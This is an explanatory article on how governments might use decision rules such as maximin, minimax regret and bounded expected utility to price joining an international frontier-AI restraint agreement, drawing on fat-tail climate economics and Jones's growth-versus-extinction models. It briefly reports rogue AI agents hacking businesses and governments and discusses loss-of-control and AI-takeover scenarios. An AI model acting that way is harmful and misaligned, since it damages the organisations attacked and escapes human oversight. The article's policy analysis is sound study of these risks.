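# How governments could decide on AI restraint when expected values break down: maximin, minimax regret, robust decision-making and satisficing

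## The choice a government faces, and the rules it could use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would stop or cap the development of such models, and some proposals offer benefits to states that join. A government that receives such an offer can either develop frontier AI or restrain, which means forgoing frontier AI under the agreement and taking the benefits. The usual tools of public policy are poorly suited to this choice because development might bring enormous gains or a catastrophe, and nobody has reliable odds for either. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for such cases. The rules can differ on how large the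 benefits must be before restraint becomes the better option.

### What a state gives up and what it gets

Restraint can take several forms, and what a government would give up depends a good deal on the terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies an agreement among the NATO members and China that caps the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Such a cap would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter. Its parties would prohibit any activity that materially advances towards AI far beyond human ability. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group describe a "hardwired pause", in which factories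 stop making chips that can train new frontier models but keep making chips that only run approved ones. States would then keep the economic benefits of the AI they already have.

The choice also depends on how long the agreement lasts. Finke observes that most proposals envision an end to the agreement, because a broad restriction means forgoing the benefits of AI for as long as it holds. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation specifies the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

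Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the benefits a state could receive into resources for building AI (computing power, data, trained people), access to finished systems, and a share of the money. They suggest that the states at the frontier could make these benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, found that such agreements often offer clear benefits to induce states to join or remain.

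Dennis and colleagues also explain why a state might accept. If the promise is credible, a state behind the frontier may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by entering a risky winner-takes-all race. They also warn that frontier states could renege and leave the recipients more dependent than before, so the argument depends heavily on the promise being credible.

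Some proposals add a threat to the payment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that states taking part in the regime keep their access to state-of-the-art chips, while states that stay out risk losing it. The 2025 draft treaty would similarly allow only its parties to own or operate the chips that might lead to superintelligence. The payment raises the value of restraining, while the loss of chips lowers the value of developing, and either could make restraint worthwhile for a state.

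Leading states are a harder case, because a state that already has the best models gains little from access to someone else's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents benefit sharing mainly as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront. A leading state can still gain its rivals' restraint, which may matter a great deal to a government that fears a race. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which gives some idea of how much or how little a leader would be giving up.

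### Why both extremes count

Economists have begun to model the best and worst outcomes of AI together. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. The "p(doom)" in the title is the probability that AI leads to human extinction. If the AI's goals match human welfare, they expect economic growth to rise towards the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. At 25%, an economy doubles in a little over three years. If the goals do not match, the outcomes they consider include extinction, at once or later.

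In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who acts for all of humanity would pay heavily to lower the risk of extinction, and may prefer not to build such AI if the risk cannot fall to zero. This result assumes realistic risk aversion. If welfare rises without limit as people grow richer, the expected gains can outweigh the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner do not claim to know that the growth will come. Electricity shortages or limits on shrinking chips could hold it back, and they acknowledge a middle position, common among economists, that both the hopes and the fears are hugely exaggerated.

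AI research offers no firmer odds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Experts disagree about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report puts no number on the risk, describing its likelihood as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme.

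Their evidence ends in December 2025, and they judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control. Since then, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, rogue AI agents have tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. These incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they make the possibility harder to dismiss as a thought experiment. Canada, five other governments and ten AI companies have signed the declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which describes the "opportunities and risks" of frontier models as "inherently global". Neither the United States nor China has signed. The commitments that BetaKit lists cover testing, disclosure and shutdown, and do not include a promise to forgo development.

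A government thus has reasonable grounds for thinking that AI could prove to be an ordinary technology, transform the economy or end in disaster. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting timing problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society unprotected.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

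The economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of this predicament in 1921, when he argued that "risk" sometimes means a quantity people can measure and sometimes means something they cannot. Economists have since kept the word for the first kind. A roulette player faces risk, because the player knows the possible results and their probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, people can describe the possible outcomes but do not know their probabilities, or dispute them. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and wrote, "We simply do not know." Under ignorance, a decision-maker cannot even list the possible outcomes.

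There are no sharp lines between these conditions. An official may not know the probability of a disaster but still be confident that it lies between 1% and 10%. Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should go ahead, whatever the probabilities within that range. This method, called breakeven analysis, fails for frontier AI because the plausible results of development range from large net losses to large net benefits.

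Not everyone accepts that deep uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. On this view, a government that builds frontier AI is already acting as if disaster is unlikely enough to justify the risk. The social theorist Jon Elster replied that a probability elicited from someone may still be a poor basis for action. He wrote that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but questioned whether anyone would act on it.

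The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to each side. Finke cites a remark attributed to John F. Kennedy, who put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. That figure was a judgement, since there was no record of similar crises from which to calculate it. Yet Finke attributes states' readiness to accept international inspections, which they might otherwise have found too expensive or too intrusive, to strong beliefs of this kind. Leaders do act on such numbers, but it is harder to say whether they should when other informed people would give very different ones. For frontier AI, estimates vary widely. The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collect for the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work range from 2027 to 2047, and whether its arrival will go well is harder to forecast.

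Frontier AI is therefore mostly a case of deep uncertainty. Governments can describe the main outcomes but lack agreed probabilities for them. They also face some ignorance, because the worst or best result may be one nobody has thought of yet.

### The rules and the required payment

Suppose a government has settled on a scenario list, the set of possible futures it agrees to consider, and has written down how good or bad each option would be in each scenario. It still needs a rule for using those ratings to choose an option.

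Expected value is the sum of all outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins 10 half of the time and loses 4 the other half has an expected value of 3. A government that follows the expected value rule chooses the option with the highest expected value. The rule needs a probability for every scenario. It can also fail when extreme gains and extreme losses are both likely enough that each sums to infinity, because the difference between two infinities is undefined.

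Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap, in a given scenario, between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. Neither rule needs probabilities, but both depend heavily on which scenarios are included, since a single extreme scenario can determine the choice.

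Robust decision-making (RDM) is a procedure in which analysts test plans against many futures, find where the plans fail and revise them. Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a stated standard of "good enough", without seeking the best. The standard here is a floor, the lowest outcome a government would accept in any listed scenario.

Under each of these rules, the required payment, *c*, is the smallest benefit that makes restraining at least as good as developing. If *c* is negative, the state would pay to join the agreement. A disagreement between decision theorists then becomes a difference in the sum a negotiator has to ask for or offer.

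### The payoff table

The table below gives an example for applying the rules. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the state, in abstract units. Zero is the outcome in which every party exercises restraint and keeps its word, before any payment.

| Scenario | Illustrative probability | Develop | Restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 0.5 | 5 | 0 + *c* |
| Transformation | 0.2 | 200 | 0 + *c* |
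| Catastrophe caused by development | 0.2 | −100 | 0 + *c* |
| A rival breaks the agreement | 0.1 | −10 | −40 + *c* |

In the first scenario, AI is one more useful technology, and a state that develops it gains a little. In the second, AI brings the kind of growth that Growiec and Prettner describe. In the third, development ends in disaster, and restraint prevents it. In the fourth, a rival builds frontier AI in breach of its promise. A state that has also been developing AI faces a costly contest, and a state that has restrained falls behind and loses more. The size of that loss would depend on how fast the state could resume development. Finke recommends that a party wishing to withdraw give four months' notice, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build.

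The table assumes that all parties restrain, except the rival in the fourth scenario, so restraining scores 0 in the catastrophe row. If other states kept developing AI, a state that restrained could suffer the same disaster. For the payment, Dennis and colleagues have in mind frontier states that keep earning money from advanced AI and share part of it. If all parties restrain, there are no new frontier profits to share, and the benefits have to come from existing AI systems or from ordinary sources such as trade and public budgets.

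The payment raises the restrain column by the same amount in every row, which assumes that the state receives it whatever happens. This assumption favors the agreement, and it is least plausible in the fourth row, where the rival that breaks its promise may be the one that was paying.

The table also makes restraint look worse by treating the choice as final, so that a state that restrains loses all of the 200 in the transformation row. Under a temporary agreement like the one Finke recommends, the state might lose only some years of those gains and could collect the rest once development was safe.

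All the numbers are made up for illustration and don't estimate anything about a real state or treaty. A government that regards extinction as far worse than any economic gain is good would use a much larger loss than 100, and several of the rules would then give different answers. The probabilities matter only for rules that need them, and the 0.2 for catastrophe is not a forecast. Making them add up to 1 assumes that the four scenarios cover everything that could happen, and a government deciding under ignorance can't be sure they do.

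## Why an expected value may not exist when both tails are fat

The expected value rule gives a clear answer on the payoff table because it adds only four finite numbers. With the illustrative probabilities, developing has an expected value of 21.5 (2.5 + 40 − 20 − 1) and restraining has one of −4 + *c*, so the required payment is 25.5. But the four rows stand in for a continuous range of gains and losses with no obvious largest value, and a sum over such a range may not converge to any number. Whether it does depends on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they become more extreme.

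### The tail index

The tail of a distribution is its extreme end. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability soon falls to practically nothing as outcomes grow. In a power-law tail, the probability that an outcome exceeds a size *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α, where α is the tail index. A lower index means a fatter tail. Multiplying the size by ten makes exceeding it a hundred times less likely with an index of 2, but only ten times less likely with an index of 1.

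The index determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Outcomes can be grouped into bands from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on. With an index of 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the mean as the band before it, so the total is finite. With an index of 1, every band adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many bands, so the total is infinite. With an index below 1, each band adds more than the last. For a power law that starts at 1, the mean is α/(α − 1) if the index α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

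Many fat-tailed distributions therefore have finite means. An index of 1.5 gives a mean of 3. As the index approaches 1, the mean depends increasingly on very rare outcomes. An index of 1.1 gives a mean of 11, and half of that comes from outcomes above 1,000, which have a probability of about 1 in 2,000. A sample of 500 outcomes would most likely include none of them.

Many economists call any power-law tail "fat", but Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, reserve the word for tails with an index below 1 and call those with an index between 1 and 2 "thick".

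### Infinity minus infinity

If the mean is infinite on only one side, the expected value still implies a decision, though an extreme one. If only the expected gains from developing AI are infinite, no payment is large enough to make restraint worthwhile. If only the expected losses are infinite, the state should join the agreement whatever it must give up. If both are infinite, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

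Suppose that developing AI brings either a gain or a loss of at least 1, with equal probability, and that both tails have an index of 1, so the probability density is 1/(2*x*²) on each side. To get a finite mean, an analyst ignores gains above a cut-off *A* and losses above a cut-off *B*. The gains then add ½ ln *A* to the mean and the losses subtract ½ ln *B*, which gives ½ ln(*A*/*B*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If *A* is 1,000,000 and *B* is 1,000, the mean is +3.45. A second analyst who swaps the cut-offs gets −3.45. If restraint is worth 0 plus a payment *c*, the first analyst would need to receive 3.45 to choose it, and the second would pay up to 3.45 for it. Yet they use the same distribution, and each ignores outcomes with a combined probability of only about 1 in 2,000.

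Equal cut-offs give zero because the two sides mirror each other, but they are only one possible choice, so zero need not be the true answer. An analyst who always sets *A* at a thousand times *B* gets +3.45 however far out both cut-offs lie, so examining ever more extreme outcomes doesn't show which value is right. The example is mild because the logarithm grows slowly. If both tails had an index of ½, the example's cut-offs would give +484 instead of +3.45.

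In 2004, the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a similar problem using a coin game they called the Pasadena game. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2^*n*/*n* dollars if *n* is odd and loses that amount if *n* is even. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, loses $2 on the second, wins $2.67 on the third and loses $4 on the fourth. Since the probability of needing *n* tosses is 1/2^*n*, the expected value is the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on.

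Added in that order, the terms come to about 0.69. If the player adds two negative terms after each positive one, the same terms come to about 0.35, and some other order will produce any total the player chooses. There is no reason to prefer one order over another, because the outcomes are alternatives and only one of them will happen. The older St Petersburg game, which pays 2^*n* dollars and never takes money from the player, has an expected value that is infinite but doesn't depend on the order.

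Nover and Hájek added a variant, the Altadena game, that pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game in every case. Anyone should prefer it, but the expected value rule cannot rank the two games because neither has an expected value. A government whose expected value from developing AI is undefined is in a similar position. It can see that a larger payment is better than a smaller one, but it cannot use the rule to decide whether any payment is enough.

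### Expected utility can fail in either direction

Economists usually apply expected value to utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing, because an extra dollar means less to the rich than to the poor. They most often use power utility, *q*^(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *q* is consumption and *r* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A higher *r* means a greater dislike of risk.

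With *r* = 2, the utility of consumption *q* is −1/*q*. If today's consumption is 1, its utility is −1. Halving consumption lowers utility to −2, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers utility to −100, so losses have no limit. But utility can never rise above 0, so even unlimited consumption would add only as much utility as halving consumption would remove. With *r* = ½, utility instead has a floor at 0 and no ceiling.

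Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) drew attention to what happens when power utility, also called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, is combined with fat tails. Suppose that the logarithm of consumption follows Student's *t*-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. As Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) explain in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, expected utility is then an infinite quantity divided by 1 − *r*, which is minus infinity when *r* is above 1 and plus infinity when *r* is below 1.

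A small change in beliefs can be enough to make an expected value stop existing. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, model the economy and climate with a random factor that multiplies output. In one case, the factor has a 97.8% chance of lying between 0.5 and 2 if the random shock is normal, and a 97.2% chance if the shock follows a *t*-distribution. With power utility at *r* = 2, expected welfare exists for the normal shock but not for the *t*-distributed one. They conclude that power utility is the wrong function to combine with heavy tails, and that only a utility function with both a floor and a ceiling gives a finite expected utility for every distribution.

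The same *t*-distribution gives an infinite expected level of consumption. A government that cares only about the average amount would therefore value this prospect at plus infinity, while a government with the same beliefs but *r* = 2 would value it at minus infinity. Both values are defined. Expected utility can be undefined only when utility is unbounded both above and below, as logarithmic utility (*r* = 1) is. With logarithmic utility, it is undefined if the logarithm of consumption has tails with an index of 1 on both sides, as in the cut-off example.

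An expected value of minus infinity is little help to a government either. If restraint also leaves a small chance of ruin, for example because a rival breaks the agreement, both options can have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value again can't rank them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the fat tail of losses comes from ignorance itself. He asks how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra unit to people about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor those people might be, because an extra unit is worth more to the poor. If consumption growth follows a normal distribution and everyone knows its spread, a textbook formula gives a finite answer.

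In Weitzman's model, nobody knows the spread. People infer it from *n* past observations, starting from a prior belief that gives each possible spread *s* a weight proportional to 1/*s*^*k*. Weitzman chose this form partly because it does not depend on the units of measurement. People then average the normal curves for all the spreads that remain possible. Large spreads keep some weight and thicken the tails, so the average is a *t*-distribution with *n* + *k* degrees of freedom. The probability of a collapse in growth now falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. For large enough collapses, the exponential rise outweighs the fall in probability, so the price is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the price stays infinite for any finite number of them.

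An infinite price is not usable, so Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, representing the level at which a society dies, and ties it to the amount people would pay to reduce the risk of that death. With *r* = 2, if the value of a life is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If the value is 1,000 times, which Weitzman thinks more fitting for a whole civilisation, the floor is about 0.1%. By his "dismal theorem", the price grows without limit as the value of a life does, whatever *n* and *k* are. If that value stays fixed while observations accumulate, the price converges on the right figure. But nobody knows the value, and it may be very large.

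Weitzman anticipated the objection that one can cut off the tail. He accepted that this removes the infinity, but said it leaves a large number that "depends nonrobustly upon artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand". This is the same problem as with the cut-offs *A* and *B*, but only on the loss side. He thought it mattered in practice because his rough reading of climate studies suggested a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C, though he described these figures as extremely crude.

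### What the critics dispute

Nordhaus (2010) argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that Weitzman's theorem needs much more than a fat tail. In his simpler case, consumption has a power-law tail near zero, so the chance of it falling below a fraction *q* of its present level is roughly *q*^κ. Converting consumption into power utility with relative risk aversion *r* divides the index κ by *r* − 1. With κ = 3 and *r* = 2, the utility losses still have an index of 3 and a finite mean. The mean becomes infinite only when *r* reaches 4, which lowers the index to 1, and Nordhaus considers that higher than people's observed risk aversion. Weitzman's result is stronger because he puts the power law on the logarithm of consumption, which leaves far more probability close to zero.

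Nordhaus also estimated the index from falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. Neither is low enough for the theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion. But the worst cases were mainly wars and commodity shocks, and a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them. National disasters are therefore weak evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once.

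*Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, by McKitrick, traces the infinity to Weitzman's use of a logarithm to measure the change in consumption, an approximation that is accurate only for changes of up to about 15%. McKitrick substitutes the exact percentage change and assumes that every outcome between a worst case and a 50% gain is equally likely. People would then give up 0.9% of their present consumption to insure against the worst case if it is a 25% loss of consumption, and 13.3% if it is a 95% loss.

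These figures are moderate mostly because of McKitrick's choice of worst case. In his formula with *r* = 2, the price is inversely proportional to the consumption left in that case. A 99% loss gives a price of about 67% of current consumption, and a 99.9% loss gives more than six times current consumption. These losses match Weitzman's two floors. McKitrick accepts that the price becomes infinite if everything can be lost, but argues that insurance is then pointless because nobody would be left to collect it. That is a fair objection to saving for people who will not exist, but a weaker one to an agreement meant to prevent the loss.

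Several economists had objected that an infinite price for the first tiny unit passed to the future does not mean people should give up everything. Once people have safely passed on a moderate sum, future consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the price of further units is finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agrees, provided that the sum is certain to arrive. But cutting emissions only makes a catastrophe less likely. In his extension of the model, with damages that rise as the square of warming and a common estimate of the tail of warming, welfare can diverge at every level of emission cuts once *r* exceeds 1.5. An agreement on AI is more like emission cuts than a safe transfer, since it would lower a risk without removing it.

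Millner is more sympathetic to doubts about where the fat tail comes from. Weitzman's prior is one way to represent ignorance, but another standard method, which picks the distribution that assumes least beyond the known facts, produces a thin tail. Physics may also limit the hazard, since in a simple climate model that Millner presents, warming by any given date has an upper limit even if the climate's sensitivity has none.

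Millner does not think that a limit on temperature solves the problem, because consumption could reach zero well below that limit. When *r* is 1 or more, any positive chance of zero consumption makes expected power utility minus infinity. He therefore blames the utility function. A function with a floor removes the infinity, but someone then has to decide how bad a catastrophe is.

### Testing the tails

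Anthoff and Tol regard the theorem as mathematically sound but asked whether it holds in models less abstract than Weitzman's. They restated it as a claim that the social cost of carbon, the damage in money from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, has a tail index below 1. They ran three climate-economy models (DICE, PAGE and FUND) 100,000 times each with varying inputs and applied six statistical estimators of the index.

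With a 1% yearly discount on future welfare and a risk aversion of 1, the more reliable estimators put the tail index at about 9 or higher for DICE and between 3.4 and 4.2 for PAGE, so both models have finite means. For FUND, five of the six estimators put it between 0.6 and 0.9, which implies an infinite mean. When Anthoff and Tol raised the discount to 3%, all six estimates for FUND rose above 1. They attribute much of the difference between the models to how each treats damage. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, so consumption can run out. DICE removes a proportion of consumption, so some always remains. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its input distributions have upper and lower limits.

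They then examined published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The tail index came out between about 1.0 and 1.3, too close to 1 to rule out an infinite mean. The 2021 paper concludes that they cannot reject the dismal theorem on this evidence, and the journal version, *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), describes the result as "qualified support". Even if the mean exists, a few very rare outcomes supply much of the total when the index is this close to 1.

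### Whether the payoffs of AI are this extreme

This evidence is about climate change and national economic disasters. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids as a possible tail event, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Estimating a tail index requires a record of extreme outcomes or a model that generates them. There is no record of AI transforming or destroying an economy, so an index for AI would depend on assumptions about how the gains and losses arise.

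Rapid growth is one way to get a very fat tail of gains. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 25% a year, which is within the range that Growiec and Prettner discuss, and each year there is an illustrative 10% chance that this growth stops for good. Each further year of growth makes the economy 1.25 times as large but is only 0.9 times as likely, so it contributes 1.125 times as much to the expected size as the previous year. The contributions keep growing, so their sum is infinite. The tail index is about 0.5. If the chance of stopping were 25% a year, the contributions would shrink, the index would be about 1.3, and the mean would be finite.

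Growth at this rate can't go on for ever, because energy and materials are finite. Limiting how long it lasts makes the mean finite in the first case too, but the mean then depends on the limit. The expected size of the economy is about 650 times its present size if growth must end after 50 years, and about 235,000 times if it must end after 100. Few people would claim to know which limit is closer to the truth.

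Unlike gains, losses in consumption cannot exceed 100%, so infinity minus infinity cannot arise. In power utility with *r* of 1 or more, total loss is worth minus infinity, so by Millner's argument any chance of it makes expected utility minus infinity, even without a fat tail. The expected value is strictly undefined only if the government's scale has no upper or lower limit. This would happen if it counted the welfare of all future generations, treated extinction as the loss of all of them, and put no limit on how long humanity might otherwise last or how rich it might become.

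For most governments, then, the more likely problem is that the expected value exists but depends on how large they assume the extremes to be. Even the four-row payoff table has this weakness. If transformation is worth 2,000 instead of 200, the required payment rises from 25.5 to 385.5. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, with transformation still worth 200, the required payment falls to −154.5, meaning the state would pay to join.

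## Keeping expected utility by limiting the tails

A government can still use an expected value that depends on the size of the extremes if there is good reason to limit them, and many economists think there is. They think it should keep the expected value rule, using rough probability estimates and a utility scale on which even unlimited wealth has finite value. It could then calculate the required payment with ordinary arithmetic.

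### The case for the standard method

The main defence of expected utility comes from theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Savage. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility scale. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who proposes a rival rule in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), points out that the theorems don't determine which scale to use. People who care only about saving lives can be as cautious or as bold with lives as they like and still meet the conditions. The theory therefore allows a government to put a ceiling on utility.

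An older defence of expected value is that maximising it gives the best results over a long series of bets. Tarsney reports a general consensus that this argument fails, partly because nobody makes an endless series of bets. The argument is even weaker for frontier AI, because extinction would end the series.

The probabilities need not be exact, because a government often only has to know whether a risk is above or below some threshold. It can also break a hard question into easier ones, as Growiec and Prettner do with the probability of an AI catastrophe. They split it into four parts: that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, that it takes over key decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare, and that goals compatible with human welfare at first later go wrong and cannot be corrected. Setting each at 50% gives a total of about 19%. They describe such values as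 rough guesses, and the published estimates they try to match range from below 0.01% to above 95%.

### Jones's model of growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between economic growth and the risk of extinction. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. Each year, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a risk δ of extinction. After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) times its starting level, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δ*T*). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, that survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever, and that death has a utility of zero.

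One more year of AI brings extra consumption of *g*, as a share of what people already consume. It costs a δ chance of losing everyone's future. It is worth going on until the two balance, which happens when

v(*q*) = *g*/δ.

Here *q* is consumption relative to today's, and v(*q*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It equals utility divided by the product of consumption and marginal utility. Jones takes a typical American value of $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar.

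With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, *g*/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, v equals 6 + ln *q*, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, v equals 7*q* − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's. Society then stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

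If the risk is 2% a year, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, even under logarithmic utility. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", but they show how sensitive the model is near the threshold. Doubling the annual risk to 2% cuts the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

The utility function for a risk aversion of 2 is 7 − 1/*q*. It gives today's life a utility of 6 and never exceeds 7, however rich people become. Jones uses this ceiling to study a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. In a second model, society decides only once whether to adopt AI, and any extinction follows immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk that Jones finds worth taking.

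| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If risk aversion is 2 or 3, replacing fast growth with infinite wealth barely changes how much risk society should accept. This is the strongest evidence for limiting the tails, because the extreme gains that make expected values break down add little once utility has a ceiling. If risk aversion is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

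Longer lives have a much larger effect. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so the ceiling on what consumption can add doesn't limit them. When Jones gives the distant future more weight by lowering the discount rate to nearly zero, the acceptable risk of a singularity falls to 3.1% without the medical gains and rises to 91.2% with them.

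The answer therefore depends on a few judgements, but a government doesn't have to settle them precisely if its risk estimate is far from the threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 50% will refuse with a risk aversion of 2 whether or not AI doubles lifespans, unless they discount the future very little. But expert estimates are close to the thresholds. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites in later work, found a median estimate of 5% or 10% for existential risk, depending on the question. That is near or above the threshold without medical gains and well below the threshold with them.

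Jones also cautions that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, whereas many would consider extinction worse. He notes that it leaves out the option of waiting while research lowers the risk, which a temporary agreement would offer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that such work assumes a misaligned AI would harm people and does not examine whether it would have a reason to.

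Like other power utility functions with a risk aversion above 1, 7 − 1/*q* has no lower bound. Below a seventh of today's consumption, utility is negative, so life counts as worse than death. Jones's results stay finite because the only disaster in his models is extinction, which has a utility of zero. If a government thinks that AI could leave survivors in extreme misery, it has to choose a lower bound as well as an upper one, so it again has to decide how bad a catastrophe could be.

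### What payment would replace infinite wealth

Jones does not calculate a payment for restraint, but his calibration is enough to do so. Suppose that developing AI brings either infinite consumption, with a utility of 7, or extinction, with a utility of 0, while restraint means consuming at today's level for ever, with a utility of 6. If the chance of extinction is *p*, developing AI has an expected utility of 7 × (1 − *p*). This equals 6 when *p* is one in seven, or about 14%, so even infinite consumption isn't worth a greater risk.

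Below this threshold, a state needs compensation to choose restraint. At a 5% risk, developing has an expected utility of 6.65, and a state would need 2.86 times today's consumption to be equally well off under restraint. At a 10% risk, the expected utility falls to 6.3, and the state would need 1.43 times today's consumption. At 20%, the state would give up as much as 29% of its consumption to secure restraint.

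Limiting the prize to a finite size changes little. At a 5% risk, the state needs 2.25 times today's consumption if development would multiply consumption by 10, and 2.85 times if it would multiply it by 1,000. Under logarithmic utility, the state needs 6.6 times and about 520 times today's consumption for the same two prizes, and no finite sum is enough if the prize is infinite.

These figures assume that consumption doesn't grow without AI. In Jones's model it would still grow by 2% a year, which would deliver part of the gain anyway, so his own threshold for a singularity is 7.1%, half of one in seven. The consumption needed as compensation halves too. At a 5% risk, the state would need 1.43 times the consumption it would otherwise have had in every year, and at 10% it would give up 29% of its consumption to join.

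Money is less able to compensate for giving up longer lives. Under Jones's assumptions about discounting, halving the death rate makes the whole future worth a third more. An infinitely rich state without the medical advances would still have a utility of only 7, while one that developed AI successfully would have the equivalent of 9.33. If the risk is below 25%, no amount of consumption can make up for forgoing AI. A government that expects AI to defeat disease could therefore reject an agreement that offered only money, but might accept one that also shared medical advances from existing AI.

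The compensation also depends on how rich a state is. For a country at half the American average, today's utility is 5 on the same scale, and infinite wealth would be worth a risk of two in seven. At a 5% risk, it would need to reach the same level of consumption as the United States would, which is 2.86 times the current American level and 5.7 times its own. Poorer states would then be harder to win over if they have the same attitude to risk and face the same chance of success.

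### Paying to lower the risk

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), applies the same reasoning to spending on AI safety, assuming that AI development goes ahead. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%.

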